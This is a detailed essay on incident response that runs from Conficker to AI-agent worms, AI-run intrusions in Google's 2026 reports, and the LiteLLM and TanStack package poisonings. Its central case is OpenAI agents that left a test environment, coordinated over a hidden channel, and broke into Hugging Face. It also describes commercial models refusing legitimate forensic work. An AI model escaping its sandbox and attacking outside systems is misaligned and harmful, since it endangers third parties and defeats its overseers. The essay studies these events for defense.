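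Blocking had required the consent of about a hundred registries, but cleaning required millions of owners to act, and many didn't know their computers were infected. Some ran pirated copies of Windows and avoided updates. The worm also disabled updates, blocked access to security websites and could return on a USB stick after an owner removed it. Internet providers could identify and contact infected customers, but doing so cost them money.

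The group's success at blocking may have made this harder. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. They think this was a mistake, since a computer open to one worm is often open to others. About 15 percent of the internet addresses in the records of a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's. Shared and changing addresses can distort that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 percent.

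Because so many machines were still infected, someone had to keep blocking domain names indefinitely. Members described burnout, and several wanted a small paid staff for the daily work. Some country registries stopped blocking Conficker C's names. One member thought another botnet, Zeus, grew so large because everyone was working on Conficker. Piscitello concluded that blocking doesn't scale and that an informal response may not last. ICANN had an interest in that conclusion because it was then proposing a permanent emergency team, but the volunteers' accounts support it. ICANN also created a faster way for registries to get contract waivers in an emergency.

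Some of these infections never went away. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes industrial networks where the first proper inspection in years commonly finds 10 to 70 different worms. The computers are too old for modern security software, and the operators can't shut them down because production depends on them.

### What an AI agent changes

The defense worked because Conficker was predictable once someone had read its code. Every copy of a variant used the same formula to generate domain names, and the worm's creators could change the formula only by distributing a new version. SRI published its analysis of Conficker C within days of the first sightings, more than three weeks before the worm was due to start using its new domain names.

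In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that lacks this weakness. An AI agent examines each target and devises a way in, rather than relying on a fixed attack. It uses an openly available language model that runs on machines the worm has already taken over. Someone who captured a copy could read its instructions and study its model, but couldn't compute what it would do on the next network. No single patch would stop it, whereas one patch had closed the original Conficker's only way in.

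*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in fifteen week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, an AI-driven worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. It also exploited three flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. But the researchers had made the network deliberately vulnerable and hadn't tried to make the worm stealthy, so the trials are better evidence that it can adapt than that it would spread unnoticed on a well-run network.

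Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. This was also true of Conficker, which used its victims' machines to spread. The new worm also uses victims' machines for its AI reasoning, so no AI company can stop it by closing an account.

Some AI-driven worms would lack that independence. Malware that uses a commercial model has to carry an access key, which the provider can revoke, much as a registry could block a domain name. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne searched a year of files on a malware-scanning service for such keys. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports that they found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys, and that a related search for embedded AI instructions uncovered previously unknown malware. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most of the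 files with keys were harmless.

An attacker who wants to send new instructions to a spreading worm still needs a way to reach its copies, and defenders who capture a copy can study how it receives instructions. But an AI agent that can plan for itself may not need new instructions, which would leave defenders with no contact point to block.

The worm still needs a path to the next machine and enough computing power to run its model. Conficker hid partly by using very little of its host's capacity, which would be difficult for a worm that runs a language model, so owners may have a better chance of noticing it. Dividing networks into segments, revoking stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing patches would still slow or stop it. But the owners of individual networks have to do this work, and many of them never managed to remove Conficker.

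## Incident response teams against attacks run by AI agents

The Conficker group could calculate the worm's future domain names and block them in advance. Incident response teams can rarely act that early. They usually learn of an attack from its first victim and then try to warn everyone else before the attacker reaches them. AI agents leave less time for these warnings and can also change the details of the attack that a warning describes.

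### How a warning travels

A typical warning contains a few indicators and perhaps a paragraph on how the attacker got in. The sender usually attaches conditions, because the warning may reveal who the victim was or tip off the attacker.

Most teams express these conditions with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. Recipients of a RED warning may not pass it on to anyone. AMBER lets them tell colleagues and clients who need to know, while AMBER+STRICT limits them to colleagues. GREEN allows sharing within a community, such as the banking sector, but not in public, and CLEAR sets no limit. The labels have no legal force of their own, so a team that ignores them mainly risks that others will stop sharing information with it. Anyone who wants to share a warning more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender, who may be busy dealing with the break-in.

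Many teams exchange indicators through MISP, a free platform that began in the Belgian military in 2011. CIRCL, a response team in Luxembourg, now leads its development. An organization can run its own MISP server and connect it to others. An analyst enters an incident and chooses how far the details may spread, from the analyst's own organization to every connected server. When two reports contain the same indicator, MISP links them, so two victims can discover that they face the same attacker. A recipient can also feed the indicators into its firewall automatically.

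Personal trust groups are mailing lists and chat groups whose members vouch for newcomers, as members of the Conficker group did. People use them to share things they wouldn't put on a platform, such as a hunch or the name of a victim that hasn't gone public. A phone call to a friend is fast, but it reaches only one person, and the information isn't in a form that a firewall can import.

Suppose an attacker breaks into a hospital's mail server at 9 a.m. on a Monday. An analyst notices an odd login at 1 p.m. and by 5 p.m. has found the address of the attacker's server. The hospital's lawyer has gone home and doesn't approve sharing the address until 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The national response team spends three hours checking that no legitimate service uses the address, then publishes it on MISP. A second hospital imports new indicators automatically and blocks the address by 1:15 p.m. on Tuesday.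 A small clinic gets the warning by email, and its part-time technician reads it at 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

In this invented but fairly ordinary example, the second hospital was protected after a little over 28 hours and the clinic after 48. Waiting for the lawyer took 17 of those hours, while the transfer between computers took 15 minutes, so faster sharing software would barely help.

 

Agreeing on permission in advance would save far more time, and the clinic would benefit most from someone who could install the block for it.

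### What researchers have measured

In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared the indicators that two leading security companies sold to their customers. The two feeds had almost nothing in common with each other, or with four large free ones. Even for the 22 groups of attackers that both companies claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5 to 4 percent. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one company had it about a month after the other on average.

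Such a low overlap suggests that each company saw only a small part of what the attackers were doing. If both companies had sampled the same pool of attacks at random, the share of one company's findings that the other also had would estimate how much of the pool the other had seen. A 4 percent overlap would then mean that a feed covers about 4 percent of the activity. The two companies watch different customers, so their samples aren't random, and their coverage could well be higher. Still, anyone who bought only one feed missed most of what was in the other.

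Interviews with 14 security professionals who used paid feeds weaken the case for pooling indicators. The professionals worried less about coverage than about their analysts' time, and a much larger pooled feed would have given those analysts more to sort.

For *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about 6 million records that ten sources had shared between 2014 and 2023 in STIX, a standard format for such data. About 72 percent of the web addresses appeared in the shared data no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a popular malware-scanning service, but malware signatures were shared much more slowly. Web addresses and malware signatures together made up more than 90 percent of the data. Only 0.09 percent of the indicators came with a rule for detecting an attack.

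Neither study measured how many attacks the shared data prevented. That would be hard to do, since nobody knows which recipients the attacker would otherwise have reached.

Many intruders hand their access to a second group, which may then steal data or demand a ransom. Response teams now often have almost no time to warn the victim before this handover. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, showing that the median time to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software in advance, which is ordinary automation and doesn't require AI.

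### What Google saw in 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes regular reports on how hackers use AI, based partly on break-ins that Mandiant investigates. During 2026, these reports described attackers handing more and more of their work to AI.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit its analysts believed was developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let an attacker who already had a password get around the second login check in a popular administration tool. Criminals planned to use it against many targets, but Google alerted the maker first, which may have prevented the attack.

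The September report described a faster operation, in which attackers broke into an organization's cloud account and gave an AI coding chatbot there a prompt and a set of written instructions. In less than six hours, they planned, built and ran a campaign that captured thousands of credentials belonging to other organizations. According to CyberInsider, the agents managed the scans, fixed errors and switched internet addresses without constant human input. Google considered the agents' speed and independence more important than the individual techniques, which were old.

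Google had not yet seen attackers run a system that both found zero-days and exploited them against real targets without human help. One China-linked espionage group had tried to build an agent that could study a target and choose its next step, but had not succeeded.

By autumn, criminals and spies could run ready-made software that uses several AI agents to plan and carry out an intrusion. The software was made for penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. On October 30, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders advice on one such framework, Artex, after a number of highly automated intrusions. Attackers used another, Cairn, against the aerospace sector, according to Geller's *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (2026).

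On November 16, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack by hackers to run without human involvement at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the central tool, which Google named exploit_agent. It continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after a patch to find what the patch repaired, so it can write an exploit and launch it at once. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

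This made Google's September caveat outdated, though perhaps only in part. As Otto describes it, exploit_agent starts from a published patch, so the software's makers already knew about these flaws. Someone also had to set the system up, since a configuration file included instructions on where to enter access keys.

Many AI-generated exploits don't work. On October 21, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them useless and probably AI-generated. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, but it's unclear from one month's count how many of them AI found.

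Attackers can now use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. CERT-EU, which had already warned that exploitation often begins before a patch exists, advises organizations to repair critical flaws in exposed systems within days. Until then, they can filter out attacks before they reach the vulnerable system. A company that runs such filters for many customers can update them all within hours, which would protect even a clinic whose technician has not yet read about the flaw.

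### When every victim sees a different address

An indicator helps only while the attacker keeps using it. If an attacker uses one address for a time *T* and spreads the attacks evenly over that time, a warning that arrives after a delay *d* can stop at most 1 − *d*/*T* of them. With a delay of about 28 hours, as in the hospital example, the warning could stop up to 92 percent of the attacks if the attacker kept the address for two weeks, up to 42 percent if the attacker kept it for two days, and none if the attacker kept it for six hours. An agent that sets up a new server for every victim defeats even an instant warning, because nobody else will see that address.

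Attackers are becoming harder to block. Google's May report describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware whose operators can replace its control servers and AI access keys while it is running, so blocking one server doesn't disable it. In the six-hour campaign, the agents changed addresses automatically. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the attackers could send their traffic through the victim's own addresses, so other organizations that blocked those addresses might have cut off an innocent company.

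The proposed response is to share patterns of attacker behavior. The security analyst David Bianco argued for this in 2013 with his "pyramid of pain," which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. File fingerprints and addresses take almost no effort to replace, tools take more, and ways of working take the most. AI may shrink these differences, since an agent can write itself a new tool in minutes. But an intruder still has to find passwords, reach other machines and get the data out. A rule could flag a computer that normally only processes files but suddenly requests passwords for other systems, whatever address the attacker uses.

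Using such rules takes the recipient much more work than blocking a known address. Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day and a rule wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them. That makes 100 false alarms a day, which would take 25 hours to check at 15 minutes each. The rule also depends on detailed logs, which a small clinic may not keep.

Teams also lack standard terms for some of what AI agents do in an attack. They usually describe attackers' behavior with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each known attack technique a number. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with the catalogue. All of them fitted its categories, but it had no numbers for the behavior that distinguished the most dangerous attackers, such as having an AI agent direct the whole attack and change plans in real time. Two attacks can therefore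 have the same ATT&CK description even if an agent finished one in minutes and a person spent weeks on the other.

The agents leave plenty of behavior for defenders to observe. Otto reports that the tools Google examined sacrificed stealth for speed and left noisy traces, although CERT-EU had expected AI-assisted intrusions to be stealthier as well as faster. It may also help defenders that a few frameworks are popular. Cairn is open source, so one defender can run it in a laboratory, see what it does and write detection rules for everyone else. SRI did something similar when it analyzed the Conficker worm, though a framework that plans each attack afresh will be harder to predict. Attackers could also tell their agents to slow down to avoid detection.

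### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had left a test environment, but Hugging Face didn't know either of these facts at the time.

The first action investigators recovered dates from early Thursday, July 9, when the agents were working from an outside server. On Saturday, July 11, they got into Hugging Face's systems with a malicious dataset, which the company's software processed automatically. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running commands on a single worker process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that almost two-thirds of the 17,613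 recovered actions took place that weekend.

Hugging Face used a language model to sort alerts from its security systems, and the connection between several alerts revealed the break-in. Afterwards, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

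On Monday, July 13, Hugging Face cut the agents off by closing the two routes through which a dataset could run code, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing the affected credentials. The company controlled all of these systems, so it didn't need anyone's permission, whereas the Conficker group had to persuade about a hundred registries.

A list of malicious addresses would have been of little use because the agents worked from many short-lived servers and kept moving their control point between public services. OpenAI later found that one of the agents' channels ran through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, which a script on the captured machines checked every five seconds for new commands. To block that address, Hugging Face would have had to block part of its own website. But a rule could look for data-processing machines that fetch the same file every five seconds, which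 is unusual behavior.

The company still had to find out what the agents had done. While stopping them, its staff had recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside server, which few victims are lucky enough to do. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which investigators sorted about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), but investigators had to go through the failures to find the actions that had worked.

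Hugging Face first tried to do this with leading commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The material contained real attack commands, and the models refused much of the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers, and used it to decipher most of the commands the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. The team ran the model on the company's own machines, so the attack data and stolen credentials stayed there.

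The refusals were understandable, since an attacker could submit the same commands and pretend to be investigating them. Hugging Face stressed that it wasn't arguing against safety measures. AI companies can verify defenders in advance, as an OpenAI program mentioned by CERT-EU does, but a team that applies on the day of a break-in may not be approved in time. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. That is much easier for a company whose business is hosting AI models than for a clinic, which would probably need a response team or an ISAC to keep one ready for it.

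### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. It had worked out that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible, but didn't know which model powered it or who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.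 OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21.

Hugging Face later clarified that the agents had taken over an unprotected program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and had not hacked Modal itself. A defender who believed that Modal was compromised might have blocked a legitimate provider. Hugging Face also corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the whole campaign at about four and a half days and the part inside Hugging Face at about two and a half.

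Early accounts of the Hugging Face break-in usually described a single agent. Two staff members of the AI evaluation organization METR and a contractor for Redwood Research found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that several agents had coordinated the break-in on a shared message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 of them. In late July, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets. OpenAI's technical report adds that they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

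### What a common channel would have changed

A common channel could have helped most between July 13, when Hugging Face cut the agents off, and July 20, when the two companies compared their evidence. Hugging Face's logs contained a hostname that OpenAI could recognize as its own, but the July 16 announcement didn't list any hostnames or accounts. If Hugging Face had found the name quickly and posted it where OpenAI's security staff would see it, OpenAI might have stopped its agents several days earlier, before July 19, when agents gained administrator control over a group of servers in OpenAI's research systems.

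Hugging Face itself would have gained little from this, because it had already dealt with the agents. To protect it, OpenAI would have had to send a warning before July 11. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alarms about its agents on June 27 and July 5. After the second alarm, staff took the affected system offline and reported a software flaw to its maker, JFrog, but the tests resumed on July 7. The incident response leads didn't yet know how much the agents were communicating with one another, so they couldn't have warned others about it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

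The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Its value in a case like this would depend on what members were required to report and how soon. A developer whose agents have broken into another company has good reason to consult its lawyers before telling anyone else, and Dominioni and Hinkel found that response teams already withhold information to protect their reputations. A voluntary exchange would therefore probably receive many reports about outside attackers but fewer about members' own agents, which is the kind Hugging Face needed.

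Members could compare some evidence without revealing it. Each company could convert the stolen credentials it found into fingerprints and upload only those. Companies with matching fingerprints would know to call each other, and because credentials are long and random, nobody could work them out from the fingerprints. In July, however, OpenAI didn't find the credentials until its own investigation was under way, so this would have saved a few hours at most. Fingerprints of hostnames would have matched sooner, but outsiders can guess a hostname and check whether its fingerprint is on the list.

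The exchange would also have to decide whom to admit. Hugging Face's evidence would have been most useful to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it and which wanted to stop them. A criminal group that joined under a false name would use the same evidence to learn which traces to avoid leaving, as some members of the Conficker Working Group feared the worm's author was doing on their mailing list.

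## Poisoned software packages: strangers who raised the alarm in minutes

An attacker who hides malware in a popular software package doesn't have to break into its users' machines, the way the agents had to break into Hugging Face, because those machines download the malware themselves. Attackers did this repeatedly in 2026. In the two best-documented cases, LiteLLM and TanStack, outsiders raised the alarm.

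### How a poisoned package spreads by itself

Developers assemble most programs from packages, which in turn depend on other packages. When someone installs a package, the installer fetches it and all its dependencies from a registry, often taking the newest version of each. Build servers, which assemble and test software automatically, may do this many times a day. A malicious version can therefore reach thousands of machines within minutes, including many whose owners have never heard of the package.

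Some of those machines also hold credentials for publishing packages. According to PyPI, attackers steal these credentials and use them to put malware into more packages, repeating the cycle as long as it yields new credentials. Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that first struck npm in 2025, automates this cycle. Each worm steals a developer's publishing credentials and republishes the developer's other packages with a copy of itself inside.

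Suppose an infected package reaches *n* machines before somebody removes it, one machine in a hundred belongs to a maintainer, and each maintainer controls five packages. Each infected package then leads to 0.05*n* more. If *n* is 1,000, that is 50 new infected packages. If *n* is below 20, it is less than one, and the worm dies out. A package that people install ten times an hour takes two hours to reach 20 machines, but one that people install hundreds of times a minute takes only seconds, so no human can react in time to prevent the first round of infections from a popular package.

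### A crash on one engineer's machine

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use AI models from many companies through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week, and the machines that run it often hold valuable access keys.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers put malware into Trivy on March 19, 2026. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a fixed version, and the malware stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both versions stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets.

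Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a code editor plugin had installed LiteLLM on a machine at the company, which sells AI research tools. The malware kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. The runaway copying was a bug, since malware that steals passwords works best unnoticed.

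Callum McMahon, an engineer at the company, investigated the crash with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison (2026) recounts in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* that Claude downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated container and found the malicious file there too, so the file had not come from some other infection on McMahon's machine. McMahon then wrote to LiteLLM's maintainers and to PyPI's security address, which Claude had suggested. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried in July refused to help with much of its investigation, but here one helped an engineer turn an unexplained crash into a report that PyPI could check.

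PyPI received 13 reports through the malware-reporting button it had added in 2024. Its administrators then quarantined the whole project, including the good versions. They lifted the quarantine that evening, after the malicious versions were gone.

### Forty-six minutes or two and a half hours

Accounts of the attack differ on how long people could download the malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but also warns anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk of FutureSearch, who used PyPI's data to count 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes.

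PyPI's incident report gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. This is the most reliable figure because PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the records. The shorter figures also conflict with the rest of the timeline, since McMahon discovered the malware 69 minutes after the first upload and could still download it. The 16:00 limit is cautious. LiteLLM says it and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions by then, but the quarantine had already stopped new downloads.

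The 46-minute figure may be a slip. An anonymous timeline, *LITELLM BACKDOOR*, puts the quarantine at 13:25, which is 2 hours 46 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's shorter total would fit the same quarantine time if PyPI counted from the second upload.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads over the whole exposure, or about 780 a minute. Hnyk's count probably covers only part of that period. Neither figure shows how many victims there were, because one build server can download a package many times and security scanners download it too. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them would have allowed the malicious version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, was not affected because it specified exact versions of its components.

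### The attack on the discussion

The people who discovered the malware discussed it publicly in an issue, or thread, on LiteLLM's GitHub page. According to Integrity360, at 12:44 bots began flooding the thread and the attackers used a maintainer's account to close it as "not planned," the label for requests a project has decided not to pursue. A user who checked the thread to see whether the report was true would have found pages of meaningless comments and seen that the owner had apparently dismissed the report.

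The size of the comment flood is uncertain. *LITELLM BACKDOOR* counts 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds, but the page has no named author, and FutureSearch reported "hundreds of bots" at the time. The lower count may cover only the first burst.

*litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) warned readers of oss-security, a mailing list for people who maintain and distribute open-source software, and linked to the first GitHub issue and a second one. Penligent (2026) listed an issue titled "full timeline and status" among the most reliable public records. The researcher Rami McCarthy published his own analysis of the malware on X. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that he also traced the attack to a maintainer's account and back to Trivy.

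The flood doesn't seem to have delayed the quarantine, because PyPI received its reports by email and through its own website. It could still have harmed users, who downloaded the malicious versions another 20,000 to 30,000 times between the start of the flood and the quarantine, assuming an average download rate. A project where people can only report malware in a public thread that its maintainers control would be much more vulnerable to such a flood.

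### TanStack: 84 malicious versions in six minutes

TanStack is a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), which the project published on the day of the attack, traces the attack to a pull request (a proposed code change) that an outsider opened at 10:49 UTC on May 11. One of TanStack's automatic checks ran code from the pull request before anyone had reviewed it. That code planted malicious files in a store of reusable components that TanStack's release process also used. The attacker then removed the changes from the pull request and closed it, 42 minutes after opening it.

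Nothing happened for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted a harmless change from someone else, which started the release process. The malware ran inside that process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, in batches at 19:20 and 19:26.

An outside researcher soon opened a public issue with a technical analysis and a list of 14 affected packages. The postmortem's summary credits someone at the security company StepSecurity, but its timeline gives a different username. The postmortem also gives two times for the warning, "within 20 minutes" and about 19:50. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* gives 20 to 26 minutes, which would fit a warning at 19:46, 20 minutes after the second batch and 26 after the first.

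A maintainer replied at about 20:00. Ten minutes later he removed his colleagues' permission to change the code, in case the attacker controlled their machines. Socket, another security company, phoned to confirm the attack. By about 21:00 the team had scanned all 295 TanStack packages and found the other 28 infected ones.

But the maintainers couldn't remove the malware. npm doesn't let maintainers delete a version that other packages depend on, a rule that protects users from losing software they rely on. They could only deprecate the versions, which displays a warning but still allows installation, and ask npm's staff to remove the files. They began deprecating them at about 21:00, and npm removed the files later that evening, according to Rescana. The alarm had come about 50 minutes sooner than in LiteLLM's case, but people could still install the malware for hours while the maintainers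 waited for npm's staff.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims. It believed at first that its response had succeeded, but later received a ransom demand and brought in Mandiant to investigate. According to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, OpenAI found that two employee devices were affected and that some credentials had been stolen from its internal code. In September, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported that someone had used a former employee's account and a token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a security company.

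One good warning had been enough to alert everyone, but recovery depended on every victim being thorough. Each had to find and replace every credential the malware might have taken, because one forgotten token could let the attackers back in.

### Why valid certificates did not help

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance certificates, according to GDS K S in *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise*. These certificates are signed records of which project and automated process built a package. They help against an attacker who steals a publishing token and uploads a package from somewhere else, as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM in March. A user who checked would find that LiteLLM's usual process hadn't built that package.

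TanStack's usual release process published the malware. Following recommended practice, the process obtained a short-lived credential for each publication, so there was no permanent token to steal. But the malware was running inside that process and could obtain the credential itself. The certificates correctly identified where the packages came from, but users couldn't use them to judge whether the code was safe. Linsley notes that no person had to approve each publication, and suggests checking which step of the process had published a package.

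Human approval can also fail. After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system and began signing its Docker images. On October 21, that system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that someone had accidentally published a master key in May. Staff noticed the mistake quickly and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. In October an attacker used it to obtain credentials belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and two engineers.

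A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the poisoned release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's credentials to remove the rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

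### Luck and routine scanning

The LiteLLM attackers' first version lacked the file that crashed McMahon's machine. They added it in a second version 13 minutes later. If they had stopped at the first version, his machine probably wouldn't have crashed, and the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Luck only partly explains why somebody investigated. By PyPI's estimate, 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version, so the bug reached tens of thousands of machines. If even one user in ten thousand looks closely at a strange crash, someone was likely to investigate this one. Noticing is a best-shot task, in which one person's success is enough, and a popular package has many potential watchers.

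The attackers' mistakes also helped TanStack's defenders. Linsley acknowledges that the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack much easier to notice, and that it reused published code, which researchers could recognize. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for several more hours. TanStack had no alarm of its own and learned of the attack from outsiders.

Those outsiders did have a system, however. Anyone can download a new package from a public registry and compare it with the previous version, and companies such as Socket, StepSecurity and Aikido do this continuously. They make money by scanning software, and an early public warning is good advertising. Socket's October warning about LiteLLM was on a page that also listed its sales team's phone number. This commercial interest partly solves the free-rider problem, because each company benefits enough from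 giving the first warning that it does work that protects everyone. It also gives the companies a reason to publicize the attacks that look most impressive, so their reports are better evidence of what happened in a particular attack than of how common such attacks are.

PyPI gives researchers who regularly scan its packages a faster way to report malware. It also gives extra weight to reports from trusted people and automatically quarantines a package once it receives enough of them. This system quarantined telnyx, another Python package that attackers poisoned soon after LiteLLM. The quarantine came 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, 45 minutes slower than LiteLLM's manual quarantine. Automation removes the wait for an administrator, but PyPI still has to receive enough trusted reports.

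### The later waves

The TanStack attack was part of a larger campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM cites Aikido's count of more than 170 infected npm packages and two on PyPI, including one from the AI company Mistral. Another wave infected 639 versions of 323 packages around @antv, a set of charting tools. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) adds that the malware could steal credentials even if the user cancelled the installation partway through.

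The attacks continued through the summer. On July 14, Microsoft identified an attack on the packages of AsyncAPI, a widely used set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported that in early August one compromised GitHub account spread malware across hundreds of packages. On August 28, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance. Socket found Shai-Hulud malware again in October, in a package from the company Tensorlake.

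The following times run from the first malicious upload.

| Attack | First known report or discovery | Registry blocked or removed the malware |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, March | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
| TanStack, May | about 26 min | later the same evening |
| LiteLLM, October | just under 1 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min on PyPI, 2 h 40 min for Docker images |

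In October, PyPI froze the malicious release less than half an hour after LiteLLM learned of it. It was not yet 6 a.m. in California, and Wang admits that the Docker images took almost an hour longer because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry.

### What the registries changed

The registries stopped all four of these attacks within hours, so users who had waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them. PyPI now recommends such a delay, called a dependency cooldown, and suggests three days. When PyPI published this advice in April, the installer uv already supported a rolling delay, and pip, Python's standard installer, was about to add one. In the worm example above, a cooldown would reduce *n* for everyone who used it, possibly enough for the worm to die out.

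Cooldowns also delay security fixes, which is a serious drawback now that attackers can turn a published patch into an attack within hours. PyPI therefore advises users to pair cooldowns with a tool that looks for known flaws, and some update tools skip the delay for security fixes. An attacker might exploit this exception by disguising malware as an urgent fix.

Cooldowns also create a free-rider problem. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware because he had installed it. If everyone had waited three days, nobody's machine would have crashed until then. The companies that scan each new release would still have examined it immediately, so cooldowns make everyone depend more on them. An attacker who can get malware past the scanners could also program it to stay inactive until the delay has passed.

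According to devtake, GitHub, which owns npm, instead announced plans for staged publishing, which would add a review period before a new version becomes available. This would protect users who never change their settings, but someone has to review the release, and an attacker with two stolen identities may be able to approve it.

TanStack restricted who can change its automated processes and made its shared store of components harder to tamper with. Its maintainers also discussed whether to stop accepting pull requests from outsiders. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, they disagreed most about this idea, because many maintainers first joined a project by submitting a pull request.

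### Whether the attackers used AI

There is no good public evidence that AI agents carried out the LiteLLM or TanStack attacks. FutureSearch, LiteLLM and TanStack all describe malware that followed fixed instructions. Stealing a credential, looking up the owner's packages and republishing them doesn't require any difficult decisions. Trent (2026) writes in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that the attacker's hands "come off the keyboard" after the first break-in, but this was equally true of the Morris worm.

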